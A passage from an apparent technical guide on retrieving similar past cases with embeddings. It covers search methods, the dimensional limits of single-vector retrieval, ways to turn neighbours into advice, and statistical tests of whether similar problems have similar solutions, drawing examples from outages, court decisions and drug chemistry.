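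Developers can check their encoder by computing what share of the total variance comes from its most variable coordinate. Parupudi counted anything above 1% as crowded. The check matters most for teams that average the internal vectors of an ordinary language model instead of using a model built for search. Passing shows only that cosine is a reasonable way to compare the vectors, which may still group outages by topic.

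### Exact and approximate search

Exact search compares the query with every stored vector. For 100,000 cases with 1,024 numbers each, that takes about 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second. The vectors fill about 410 megabytes. Few companies have had more than 100,000 outages, and many hospitals and courts have case collections no larger than that, so exact search is often enough. FAISS, the open-source library from Meta that Zhang and colleagues used, offers exact search and several approximate methods.

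Approximate methods save time by looking at only some of the vectors. One method sorts the vectors into clusters and searches only the few nearest the query, so it can miss a close neighbour just over a cluster's border. HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world) links each vector to some of its near neighbours and adds sparser upper layers with longer links. A search starts at the top layer and follows links to vectors closer to the query, working down to the bottom layer. There it keeps a list of the best candidates and stops when no link leads to a better one. A longer list makes the search slower but more thorough.

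An approximate search can miss the true nearest neighbour without any sign in the results. An index that finds 95% of the true ten nearest neighbours misses one neighbour every two searches on average. This hardly matters when the missing case is one of forty similar outages, but it matters more for an unusual case, which may be the only record of a failed remedy. Unusual cases can also be easier to miss because they may have few links leading to them in the index. Developers can measure how many neighbours the index misses by running exact search on a few hundred old queries and comparing the results.

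Developers of very large systems also compress the vectors. *Bekko Embedding* (2026) compares storing each number in a quarter of its usual space with storing it as a single bit, which takes a thirty-second of the space. Searching the compressed vectors alone lost accuracy. With quarter-size numbers, rescoring the top 100 results with the full vectors recovered nearly all of the loss.

### How many neighbours to use, and what else to search with

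Using several neighbours protects against a misleading record. If there are two possible responses and each neighbour independently has an 80% chance of recording the right one, the majority of five neighbours is right 94% of the time. Real neighbours are less independent, because one team may have made the same mistake in several cases.

A large k brings in cases of the wrong kind. If the company has recorded only four outages caused by a single overloading client, those four can win a vote among seven neighbours but lose among nine, even if they are the four closest. No k suits both common and rare outages, so developers have to choose k by testing on past cases. They can also use different numbers at different stages, for example retrieving 100 cases for re-ranking and showing the engineer three.

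Keyword search finds some terms that embeddings tend to blur, such as error codes, server names and drug names. Its standard scoring rule, BM25, ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives more weight to rare words. *With Argus Eyes* (2026), which is unrelated to the Kubernetes system, reports that off-the-shelf embedding search has blind spots for some named things, and that a simple classifier can predict which. A company could test its service names this way. A common method merges the keyword and embedding results by adding 1/(60 + rank) from each list to score a case. A case that ranks tenth in both lists scores 0.029, ahead of one that ranks first in one and fortieth in the other, which scores 0.026.

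Filters remove cases that cannot apply, such as outages of a service the company has since shut down or cases whose treatment the patient is allergic to. If 2% of the cases concern the affected service and the system filters after retrieving 50 neighbours, it may be left with one case or none. If it filters first, it can compare the query with every case in that 2%. But a strict filter also removes useful cases from other services that failed in the same way.

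Re-ranking uses a second model, often called a cross-encoder, that processes the new problem and a stored case together. An embedding model has to summarise the March outage before the next query arrives. The cross-encoder can compare the two texts directly and detect that one release was ten minutes old and the other ten hours. It has to run once for each pair, which is practical for 100 candidates but not for 100,000. It also cannot recover a case that the first search missed. When Wikum and colleagues let embedding models return 100 documents per question, recall improved but still fell short of what the stored vectors allowed.

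### The limit on what one vector can represent

A system with a single vector per text also has a mathematical limit, however good its training. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs so that every possible set of k documents is the correct top-k result for some query. They require a margin γ, meaning that the query's score with every document in the set must exceed its score with every other document by at least 2γ. If there are n documents and all vectors have length 1, the number of dimensions d must satisfy

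d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n.

To prove the bound, take two different sets, S and T, with a document i that is only in S and a document j that is only in T. The query for S scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the query for T scores j above i by at least 2γ. Two document vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the two query vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around the query vectors therefore do not overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d balls fit. There is one ball for each of the C(n, k) sets, which gives the bound.

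For any 10 of a million cases to be retrievable as the top 10 with a margin of 0.1, embeddings need at least 52 dimensions. The minimum is 33 for ten thousand cases and 81 for a billion. Common embeddings have 384 to 4,096 dimensions, well above these minimums, but the number actually needed can be higher. Weller and colleagues optimized vectors directly, without any text, so that every pair out of 100 documents could be retrieved. This took more than 18 dimensions, although the theoretical minimum was 4. They estimate by extrapolation that 1,024 dimensions would be enough for every pair out of about 4 million documents.

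They also list much higher minimums for larger sets, with 425 dimensions for every top-100 set out of a million and 3,296 for every top-1,000 set. More dimensions alone would not solve the problem, though. Wang, Yin and colleagues, in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* (2026), found that for vectors of length 1 the gap in scores cannot exceed about 1/√k when the collection is large. A margin of 0.1 means a gap of 0.2, so for k above about 25 no number of dimensions is enough. A system that has to return large, arbitrary sets must accept narrower gaps, which small errors in the vectors can reverse.

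*Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the system accepts the widest gap possible for a given k, the number of dimensions it needs grows in proportion to k log(n/k), where n is the number of cases. For a fixed k, each tenfold increase in cases therefore adds about the same number of dimensions, which helps explain why embeddings of moderate size can serve very large collections.

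### The LIMIT test

To test whether real models have trouble, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of people, each listing fewer than 50 things the person likes, and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes quokkas?" Each question has exactly two right answers, always from the same set of 46 profiles, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair in that set. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

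| Method | Right profiles found in the first 100 of 50,000 | Right profiles found in the first 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever, the best embedding model (4,096 dimensions) | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096 dimensions) | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (several vectors per text) | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 keyword search | 93.6% | 97.8% |

When the researchers replaced the listed items with synonyms in the small version, BM25's score fell by 89% and Qwen3's by 39%. Keyword search had done so well on the original because the questions repeated the profiles' exact words. Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a re-ranking model, answered every question correctly when given all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt.

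Weller and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to the number of dimensions, since scores generally rose with it. But in their own experiment, freely adjusted vectors handled every pair among the 46 profiles with only 12 dimensions, while models with thousands of dimensions still failed, which suggests another cause as well. S and colleagues show that five dimensions are enough in principle. If the profiles are numbered and profile j has the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴), a query's five numbers are the coefficients of a polynomial, which can be chosen to be positive at the two right profiles and negative at all the others. However, this construction leaves almost no gap between right and wrong answers, so rounding would break it in a large collection. The current version of the theorem therefore includes a margin, which the first version did not.

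The two groups also disagree about whether training helps. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar questions about other interests, and recall in the first ten results reached only 2.8%. S and colleagues, using another model, reached 40% after training on part of LIMIT and between 26% and 57% after training on variants of it. These single-vector models still did far worse than a model that keeps a vector for each word fragment and adds up the best match for each part of the question. That model got everything right after the same kind of training.

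Measurements by Wikum and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle is learning where to place a new query. They kept the stored document vectors fixed and used the right answers to search directly for the best possible query vector. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, such a vector could find more than 95% of the right documents, while actual models rarely found more than 50%. This rules out a lack of dimensions as the explanation, but it does not show that the documents are well arranged, because in a thousand dimensions a small group of documents can often be separated from the rest even when all of them are placed at random.

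A single vector per text cannot represent some patterns of relevance at any practical size. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of such patterns for which a single vector needs exponentially many dimensions, while several vectors per text need only polynomial space. These are worst cases built for a proof, and nobody has shown that outage records follow similar patterns.

For most case bases, the theorem matters less than the difficulty of training. Outages have a limited number of causes, so users will never ask for every possible set of ten. They also seldom need every relevant case. If undoing a release fixed 200 past outages, any five of them are enough, whereas a LIMIT query has only two correct profiles out of 50,000. The limit becomes relevant when users combine conditions freely, as in "outages in Europe, outside working hours, that moving traffic did not fix".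 Filters on stored fields handle such requests better than any embedding.

LIMIT also closely resembles a common situation in which a patient's record lists dozens of unrelated facts and the decision may depend on just one, such as a past reaction to an anaesthetic. One vector for the whole record will probably bury that fact. It helps to embed sections of the record separately, keep several vectors per case, or put critical facts in fields. Relevant cases are also harder to find in a larger collection. When S and colleagues added passages from MS MARCO to a collection of scientific abstracts, recall in the first ten results fell by roughly 20%, even though the new passages were unrelated to the questions. A company that merges its outage records with all its other support tickets would probably see a similar loss.

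### From neighbours to advice

The simplest way to get a recommendation from the k nearest cases is a majority vote, which picks the most common response among them. Suppose the engineer's five neighbours are two outages where people undid a release, with similarities of 0.93 and 0.91, and three where they moved traffic, with similarities of 0.62, 0.61 and 0.60. A majority vote would recommend moving traffic, although those three cases are much less similar to the engineer's outage.

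A weighted vote gives closer cases more influence, but the result depends on how the weights are chosen. Adding up the similarities gives 1.84 for undoing the release and 1.83 for moving traffic, practically a tie. Weighting each case by 1 divided by its squared distance, where the squared distance is 2 − 2 × similarity, gives 12.7 for undoing the release and 3.8 for moving traffic. Cosine scores from many models fall in a narrow band, so the raw scores often make poor weights.

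Both kinds of vote count what people did and ignore how it turned out. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Case-Based Decision Theory* (1995), a work in economics, includes the results. They proposed it for decisions where people cannot list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities, but can remember similar situations. The value of a response a for a new problem p is

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r),

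where the sum runs over the remembered cases in which somebody chose a. Here q is the old problem, s(p, q) is its similarity to the new one, r is the result and u(r) says how good that result was. The decision-maker picks the response with the highest U.

Suppose people have tried response A three times, each with a result worth 1, in cases with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They have tried response B once, with a result worth 2, in a case with similarity 0.9. Then

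U(A) = 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 and U(B) = 0.9 × 2 = 1.8,

so the sum picks A. The similarity-weighted average, which divides each sum by the total similarity of its cases, is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the average picks B.

The sum favours responses that people have tried often, and this is partly deliberate. An untried response has a sum of zero, so zero acts as the threshold for a satisfactory result. Someone whose results are above it will keep using a familiar response and never look for a better one, while someone whose results are below it will try something else. The recommendation therefore depends on where zero is set. If the company considers only results above 1.5 satisfactory, it subtracts 1.5 from each value. A's three results are then worth −0.5 each and give a sum of −1.2, while B's single result is worth 0.5 and gives 0.45, so B now has the higher sum. B has the higher average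 on either scale, because subtracting the same amount from every result doesn't change the order of the averages.

The average has the opposite weakness, since an action with one lucky result can rank above an action with twenty good ones. In the kidney-stone example, the sum of successes for small stones favoured the keyhole operation only because doctors performed it more often. The average favoured open surgery, but based on only about 24 patients among the 100 neighbours.

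## Testing whether similar problems have similar solutions in the records

All of these methods of deriving advice from neighbouring cases depend on problem-solution regularity, which the company can check in its own records before showing engineers any precedents.

### Neighbour agreement and its baselines

The basic check is called leave-one-out. The developers remove one old outage from the case base, search with its description as if it had just happened, and note whether the nearest remaining case needed the same response. They repeat this for every outage, and the share of matches is the *neighbour agreement*.

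The test should compare the correct responses rather than the recorded decisions, so the August outage should count as "block the client". Before searching, the developers should remove details known only in hindsight from the query and duplicates from the records, because both inflate the agreement. If two teams wrote up the same outage, for example, the search will match each report to the other.

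Suppose the result is 58%. To judge it, the developers need to know how common each response is. Say that undoing the latest change was right in 50% of outages, moving traffic in 30% and blocking a client in 20%. A rule that always names the commonest response is then right 50% of the time. A case picked at random matches the query with probability

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38.

The search beats the random case by 20 points, which is evidence that the embeddings carry some information about the right response. It beats the one-line rule by only 8 points, and that margin matters more for deciding whether the system is worth building.

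Baselines vary widely. *Topic Is Not Agenda* (2026) uses the same sum of squared shares to test whether embeddings place scientific papers near others from the same research community. When communities are divided most finely, two random papers match less than 0.05% of the time, so an agreement of 5% would be more than a hundred times the chance rate. In a company where undoing a release fixes 95% of outages, an agreement of 94% would be worse than always recommending that fix.

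The test also needs enough cases. With 100 outages, the 95% confidence interval around 58% runs from about 48% to 68%, which includes the trivial rule's 50%. With 500 outages, it runs from about 54% to 62%.

The overall figure can also hide large differences between responses. These invented numbers average out to 58%:

| Right response | Share of outages | Neighbour agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Undo the latest change | 50% | 78% |
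| Move traffic to another site | 30% | 45% |
| Block the traffic source | 20% | 28% |

The middle column shows how often a random case would match. Compared with that rate, the search helps a lot when a release caused the outage and hardly at all when one client is overloading the service. Compared with always undoing the latest change, it loses 11 points by missing some release outages and gains 19 on the rest. That trade may suit the company if an engineer would have tried undoing the release anyway and mostly needs help with the other outages.

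### What theory promises

Some gain over chance is what theory would lead one to expect. The proof by Boi Faltings that the assumption holds on average, in *Probabilistic indexing for case-based prediction* (1997), applies whatever the probability distributions. A small example, which is not his proof, shows how the average can hold while some problems go against it. Half of the company's outages begin with alert X and half with alert Y, and the right responses divide as follows:

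| | Undo | Move traffic | Block | Chance that two such outages match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert X | 70% | 25% | 5% | 55.5% |
| Alert Y | 30% | 35% | 35% | 33.5% |
| All outages | 50% | 30% | 20% | 38% |

Pairs of outages with the same alert have matching responses 44.5% of the time on average, against 38% for random pairs. This average can't fall below the random figure, because the average of a set of squared numbers is never less than the square of the numbers' average. But two outages with alert Y have matching responses only 33.5% of the time, less often than random pairs from the whole case base. The average gain is zero if the alert has no bearing on the right response.

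A stronger result comes from Thomas Cover and Peter Hart's *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (1967), which compares copying the nearest neighbour with the best rule that anyone could devise from the same descriptions. Even the best rule makes mistakes when identical descriptions go with different responses. Call its error rate R*. With two possible responses and unlimited cases, the nearest neighbour's error rate R satisfies

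R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*).

If the best possible error rate is 10%, copying the nearest neighbour is wrong at most 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

With unlimited cases, the nearest one has practically the same description as the new problem. If response A is right for 90% of problems with that description and B for 10%, both problems need A 81% of the time and both need B 1% of the time. They need different responses the remaining 18% of the time, so copying the nearest case's correct response is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for always choosing A. The nearest neighbour comes closer to the best rule when the uncertainty is concentrated in a few problems. If 80% of outages are clear-cut and 20% are 50/50 between two responses, both methods are wrong 10% of the time.

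R* depends on how an organisation describes its cases. If the company records only the same alert text for every outage, the best rule is wrong 50% of the time and copying a neighbour is wrong 62% of the time. Adding more cases changes neither number, but recording the time since the last release might lower both.

The Cover and Hart guarantee depends on several conditions, and real case bases meet few of them fully:

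- New problems and stored cases have to come independently from one unchanging source. Forty reports of the same faulty router are not independent, and a redesign of the service changes the source.
- The case base has to be very large. *Bounds on the Classification Error of the Nearest Neighbor Rule* adds a further term to the upper limit when the stored sample is finite. If cases vary in d independent ways, halving the typical distance to the nearest one takes about 2^d times as many cases, or 1,024 times as many when d is 10.
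- The distance has to be well behaved. Cover and Hart made assumptions about the distribution of cases, and Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the bound without them for problems described by lists of numbers. *Universal consistency of the k-NN rule in metric spaces and Nagata dimension* (2025) works out which more general kinds of distance keep the error within twice the best possible for every distribution. Embeddings are lists of numbers, so this condition is the least of the company's worries.
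- The stored response has to be the right one. If it is only the recorded decision, the bound concerns how well the system predicts what people did.
- All mistakes have to count equally, although cutting off an innocent customer is worse than undoing a harmless release.

### Mantel's test for graded solutions

When solutions are amounts, such as the compensation to pay a customer or the hours a project will take, counting matches doesn't work because two amounts are seldom identical. Mantel's test, long used in ecology and biology, instead checks whether cases whose problems are far apart also have solutions that are far apart.

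With n cases there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For each pair of cases i and j, the developers compute the distance a_ij between the problems and the distance b_ij between the solutions, and then the correlation between the two lists:

r = Σ (a_ij − ā)(b_ij − b̄) / √[Σ (a_ij − ā)² × Σ (b_ij − b̄)²],

where ā and b̄ are the averages. To find out what chance alone would give, they hand the solutions out to the cases at random and compute r again, several thousand times. If hardly any shuffle gives a value as high as the real one, chance is a poor explanation.

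Shuffling is necessary because the pairs are not independent. Fifty-one projects give 1,275 pairs, but a project that took unusually long is far from all the other 50, so 50 of the distances are large for one reason. An ordinary significance formula would treat them as 50 separate pieces of evidence. *Evaluating Time Awareness and Cross-modal Active Perception of Large Models* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which researchers shuffle the rows and columns of one distance table and leave the other unchanged. This keeps each case's distances together.

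The test does not correct for every kind of dependence. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to 78 pairs of exhibits, using the routes that visitors took past them. Each visitor's route affects several pairs at once, and the paper notes that the shuffling does not correct for this. The forty reports of one faulty router would create the same problem, so the company should merge them into one case before testing.

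Premraj and Shepperd (2005), in *Assessing Case Base Quality*, used Mantel's test on software-effort records to investigate why predicting a project's effort from similar projects worked so erratically. Of 20 studies that had compared this method with regression, 9 favoured it, 7 favoured regression and 4 were inconclusive. Their data covered 77 projects from a Canadian software house, each described by ten features. They drew 30 random case bases of 51 projects each. For each project in a case base, they ranked the other 50 once by how similar their features were and once by how close their effort was.

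The correlations between the two rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.37, and in every sample the real correlation was higher than all 4,999 from shuffled data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because two samples of 51 from the same 77 projects share about 34 of them, so the thirty results largely repeat one another. Premraj and Shepperd also describe shuffling individual distances, which produces high correlations by chance less often than shuffling whole projects would. Some regularity probably exists, but its weakness matters more to anyone planning to use these records. A correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in the rankings, and one of 0.15 for about 2%.

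Four of the neighbours of project 1 show what such a correlation means in practice:

| Other project | Rank by similarity of features, out of 50 | Difference in effort | Rank by closeness of effort, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1st | 924 hours | 17th |
| 14 | 6th | 21 hours | 1st |
| 10 | 10th | 7,714 hours | 48th |
| 4 | 48th | 301 hours | 7th |

Project 14 would have been an excellent guide to project 1 and project 10 a very poor one, although both were fairly similar to it. Before finishing project 1, a manager could not have used similarity to tell which one to follow. Similar problems can tend to have similar solutions even when the tendency is too weak to rely on.

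With enough cases, even a tiny effect is statistically significant, so it is easy to overlook how small the effect is. *OC-Distill* (2026), a study of embeddings for intensive-care patients, reports that nearest neighbours had an average diagnosis similarity of 0.251, against 0.200 for random pairs. The probability of such a difference by chance was below 0.0001. A doctor shown the nearest patient would still usually see someone with rather different diagnoses.

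Modern embeddings can show the same weakness on graded solutions. Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026), in *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, took 992 answers from a thermodynamics exam in Zurich and had a language model transcribe each one in five ways, from a literal copy to a structured summary. They embedded the transcripts with nine methods and checked whether similar answers had received similar marks from human graders. Over 122,525 pairs, the best rank correlation between similarity in embedding and similarity in marks was 0.198. The form of the transcript made more difference than the embedding method, and literal copies reached at most 0.142. Even the most similar pairs differed in marks nearly as much as random pairs did.

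Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer still suggest using the embeddings to organise answers for a human grader to review. A total mark is a crude description of an answer, since two students can lose the same number of marks for different mistakes. The correlations might be higher for marks on separate steps. All the data also came from one exam.

A correlation over all pairs can also be misleadingly low, because it includes thousands of pairs that no search would return. Suppose a company's outages fall into many small families of near-identical incidents, and the distances between families are unrelated to how much their solutions differ. Mantel's test would give a low correlation even though an incident's nearest neighbours were excellent guides to its solution. The developers should therefore also look at the closest pairs alone, as Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer did, and compare how much the solutions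 differ in those pairs and in random pairs.

### Finding the places where agreement fails

An agreement of 58% might mean that the system is moderately reliable everywhere, or that it works well for database outages and poorly for network outages. To find out, the developers can score each case separately. One way is to calculate the share of matching responses among the nearest neighbour, the nearest two, the nearest three and so on, then average these shares. If the responses to an outage's five nearest neighbours match, differ, match, differ and differ, the shares are 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 0.4, and the score is 0.61. Early mismatches lower the score more than late ones. Grouping the scores by service, alert or month shows where the search is weak.

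Free-text records often have no fixed list of responses to match. *Evaluation Measures for TCBR Systems* (Raghunandan, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2008) proposes three measures for such records. Two compare a case's neighbours among the problems with its neighbours among the solutions, and the third compares whole clusters. On health and safety incident reports, all three correlated strongly with the accuracy of a classifier, which suggests that they can stand in for expert judgement when experts have no time to label the records. A company that tries this with embeddings should check that they separate its remedies, because "move traffic to site B" and "move traffic away from site B" may well have very similar embeddings.

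Weak regions are also the best places to collect more cases. In *Complexity-Guided Case Discovery for Case Based Reasoning*, Massie, Craw and Wiratunga (2005) used a local measure to find the boundaries between classes and looked for new cases near them. This significantly improved accuracy on five public datasets. The company could similarly ask engineers to write up old outages of the kinds where the neighbours disagree.

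Disagreement among the retrieved cases and their distance from the query are separate warning signs. *Beyond the Vote* (2026) measured both for every query in tests of classification from retrieved examples. Language models beat a distance-weighted vote mainly when the retrieved labels disagreed, but even then they did worse than the vote if the examples were very distant. When the labels agreed, a language model added little to the vote.

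Premraj and Shepperd scored how reliable each project was as a guide to the others by correlating its two rankings. The correlations ranged from 0.71 for project 39 to −0.09 for project 33. Their prediction method then skipped any project with too poor a past record as a neighbour and used the next nearest instead. The total error fell at moderate thresholds but rose again at strict ones, because the method skipped many similar projects and used a distant one. Premraj and Shepperd chose the best setting by its error on the test projects, so the gain was probably smaller than it appeared.

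Reliability scores for single cases are also very noisy. Project 14, which was an excellent guide to project 1, scored 0.33 over all its neighbours but −0.8 over only its nearest five.

### Deleting cases that their neighbours contradict

A more drastic remedy is to delete suspicious cases. Dennis Wilson (1972), not the Wilson of *Case-Base Maintenance*, gave the standard method in *Asymptotic Properties of Nearest Neighbor Rules Using Edited Data*. It compares each stored case's response with the most common response among its three nearest neighbours, and marks the case if the two differ. After checking every case, it deletes the marked ones. Each new case then receives the response of the single nearest case that remains.

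Take a group of very similar outages in which undoing the release was always right, but 20% of the records wrongly show another response. Copying the nearest case gives the right answer 80% of the time. A majority of three neighbours favours undoing the release with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Editing therefore keeps about 90% of the correct records and 10% of the wrong ones. Correct records then make up 97% of the group, so the nearest record is right 97% of the time.

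Wilson calculated the results for pairs of bell-shaped distributions. In the most realistic example, where the best possible rule makes two or three mistakes in a hundred, editing with three neighbours gave an error rate about 10% above the best. His proof assumes two classes, independent cases, smooth distributions and a very large collection. For his simple problems, he estimated that the ordinary nearest-neighbour rule would need about 50 cases to come close to its limit, and the version with three neighbours about 150. These problems used one measurement each, so outages described by a thousand numbers will probably need far more cases.

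Wilson's rule cannot distinguish a rare case from a mistaken one. If only one outage in the records needed a particular response, none of its neighbours can share that response, so the rule will always delete it. The four outages caused by an overloading client would survive only if they were close to one another, but the alert text they share with release outages makes it more likely that release outages surround each of them.

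*MGKDB* (2026), a database of simulated turbulence in fusion plasmas, plotted 6,053 simulated instabilities on a two-dimensional map and compared each one's label with the labels of its 30 nearest neighbours. For 968 of them (16%), the most common label among the neighbours was different. The mismatches mostly affected types whose points lay inside a larger population of another type. Fixed rules had assigned the labels, so clerical mistakes can't explain them. An editing rule that deletes records on this basis would have removed all 968.

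Editing out the exceptions automatically raises agreement among the remaining cases, even if the system has become worse at handling real outages. The higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the editing helped. The developers need to set aside some outages before editing and measure agreement on those.

When a case's neighbours contradict it, the safer course is to check its record. *KG-Neighbor* (2026), a method for drawing maps of embeddings, treats such a case only as a candidate for review. It checks whether the item's content supports its own label and whether it supports the label most neighbours have. If the content fits only the neighbours' label, the item's label is probably wrong, and if it fits neither, the item stays unresolved. A reviewer at the company can ask the same questions of an outage report. A report that clearly supports its own unusual response is one of the most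 useful records in the case base, because a vote among its neighbours would have given the wrong advice. While doubtful cases wait for review, the system can leave them out of the vote but still let engineers find them.

### Comparing embedding methods with unreliable labels

Developers usually have several embedding methods to choose from but poor labels to judge them by. Novotna and Harasta (2025), in *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, faced this problem with decisions of the Czech Constitutional Court. The court's staff tag decisions with keywords from a list of 713, but they have no formal rules for tagging, staff change, and new legal questions arise. Novotna and Harasta used the 34,441 decisions longer than 10,000 characters, because shorter ones are mostly procedural rejections, and treated shared keywords as a sign that two decisions are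 related.

They gave each keyword a weight, log(N/n), where N is the number of decisions with keywords and n is the number with that keyword, so rare keywords count for more. The relevance of one decision to another is the total weight of the keywords they share, divided by the total weight of all the keywords that either has. If two decisions share a keyword of weight 6 and each also has a different keyword of weight 3, their relevance is 6/12 = 0.5. If the shared keyword is a common one of weight 1, their relevance is 1/7 = 0.14.

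No one can say exactly where on this scale two decisions become related, so Novotna and Harasta repeated the comparison with two cutoffs, 0.20 and 0.28. They used 2,000 decisions as queries, balanced by year, by number of keywords and by how rare the keywords were. They compared a general embedding model from OpenAI with a smaller model called BERT that they had trained from scratch on the court's own decisions:

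| Method | Related decisions among the first ten, cutoff 0.20 | Cutoff 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model, facts of the case only | 26.0% | 16.8% |
| Court-trained BERT, full decision | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| Court-trained BERT, facts only | 6.7% | 3.8% |

The order is the same at both cutoffs. To check that it didn't depend on the choice of queries, the researchers used a *paired bootstrap*. In each of 2,000 rounds, they drew 2,000 queries at random from the original 2,000, allowing repeats, and computed the difference between two methods on those queries. The OpenAI model's lead over the full-text BERT was 15.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 14.4 to 16.5. Comparing methods query by query removes much of the noise, because a decision with badly chosen keywords lowers every method's score.

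This works if the mistakes in the labels do not favour one method. If staff tended to pick keywords that appear word for word in the text, for example, a method that relies on exact words would have an unfair advantage, and resampling would not reveal it. The result also doesn't show that general models always beat specialised ones, because the court's BERT had learned only to fill in missing words and had never trained on pairs of related decisions.

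Novotna and Harasta argue that the low scores understate how good the searches are, because related decisions often have different keywords. They support this partly by calculating that, with three keywords per decision and effectively 118 in use, two decisions share 3²/118 = 0.076 keywords on average and 93% of pairs share none. But the calculation assumes keywords are assigned at random, so it describes unrelated decisions and is weak evidence about related ones.

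Their example is better evidence. They picked five decisions on whether the authorities may penalise suspects for refusing to help when police collect a DNA sample, all of which a lawyer researching the question should find. The keyword overlap between them ranged from 0.11 to 0.33. Of the ten pairs, seven reach the lower cutoff and only three reach the higher one, so the strict test would count most of these correct matches as failures. A company could make the same check with little effort by asking its engineers for a few groups of outages that certainly belong together and counting how many pairs within each group are marked as similar under its labels.

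The example also shows a limit of the keywords that better tagging would not fix. Two of the five decisions, from 2006 and 2007, came from different panels of judges who disagreed about how far the protection extends, and the court had to settle the matter with a special opinion in 2010. At the lower cutoff, these two decisions count as a successful match. That is right for a judge who wants to read everything on the subject, but a system that recommended the ruling in the nearest case would have given different answers depending on which of the two it found. To test problem-solution regularity, the court would have to record how each decision answered the legal question and measure how well those answers agree.

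## Near neighbours that need different responses

In the company's test, the nearest past outage needed a different response 42% of the time. An engineer can find out why by reading a sample of the mismatched pairs. Four kinds of mismatch are common, and a remedy for one can be useless for another. These invented pairs illustrate them:

| What goes wrong | Nearest past outage | New outage |
|---|---|---|
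| A small difference decides the response | The other site had 35% spare capacity, so engineers moved traffic there | The other site has 5% spare capacity and would fail too |
| The description lacks the deciding fact | "Requests rejected at one site"; a faulty release was the cause | "Requests rejected at one site"; one overloading client is the cause |
| Only the surface matches | The payment service rejected requests because its database had stopped | The payment service rejects requests because all its clients are retrying at once |
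| The old response is hard to adapt | Engineers undid a simple release | The release also converted the database, so undoing it takes hours |

### Small differences that decide the response

An embedding summarises a whole text, so one short detail usually moves it only a little, even if the right response depends entirely on that detail. Two patients' records may be almost identical except that one mentions a penicillin allergy. A claim filed a day after the legal deadline fails, even if it closely resembles one filed a day before the deadline.

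Chemists know this problem well because they rely on similar molecules having similar potency. A drug is more potent if a smaller amount of it has an effect. The assumption usually holds, but there are exceptions called *activity cliffs*, which are pairs of very similar molecules whose potencies differ greatly, commonly by a factor of ten or more. Many drugs work by attaching to a protein, and adding a few atoms to a drug can cause an activity cliff if those atoms collide with part of the protein or disrupt a bond that held the drug in place.

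Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, measured how much such pairs harm predictions with a test called MoleculeACE, built from potency measurements for 30 proteins. They called two molecules highly similar if their substructures, their cores, or the text strings chemists use to write them down scored above 0.9 out of 1 for similarity. A highly similar pair with at least a tenfold difference in potency counted as a cliff. For each protein, they trained 24 prediction methods on 80% of the molecules and tested them on the rest, keeping close relatives of the test molecules in the training data.

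*Correction to “Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs”* (2023) reports that fixing a software bug that had mislabelled some cliff pairs, and retraining the models, did not change the conclusions. In the corrected data, 9% to 54% of molecules belonged to at least one cliff, depending on the protein.

Errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a prediction is off by a factor of ten. All the methods tended to make larger errors on cliff molecules. The best method on average was a support vector machine, a fairly simple statistical method, which used a list of each molecule's substructures. Its error on cliff molecules was on average 0.08 higher than its overall error (a factor of about 1.2), and up to 0.32 higher for a single protein (a factor of about 2.1). Neural networks that learned directly from molecular structures generally did worse than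 the simpler methods, and more training molecules did not reliably reduce the error on cliffs.

The factor of 1.2 understates the gap between cliff molecules and the rest, because the overall error already includes the cliff molecules, which make up about half of the test set for some proteins. For case-based advice, the error on a single pair matters more than the average error, and someone who copied the potency of a cliff partner would be wrong by a factor of at least ten.

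Newer methods have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) reports that strong recent models still predict cliff molecules less accurately than other molecules. In *When Molecular Similarity Works*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) put one member of each cliff pair in the training set and the other in the test set. On three quantum-chemical properties, errors were at least 15% higher in the regions with the most severe cliffs. But their definition of a cliff is much looser than MoleculeACE's. Even in the most severe quarter, the average similarity within a pair was only about 0.11, so many of these pairs were hardly near neighbours.

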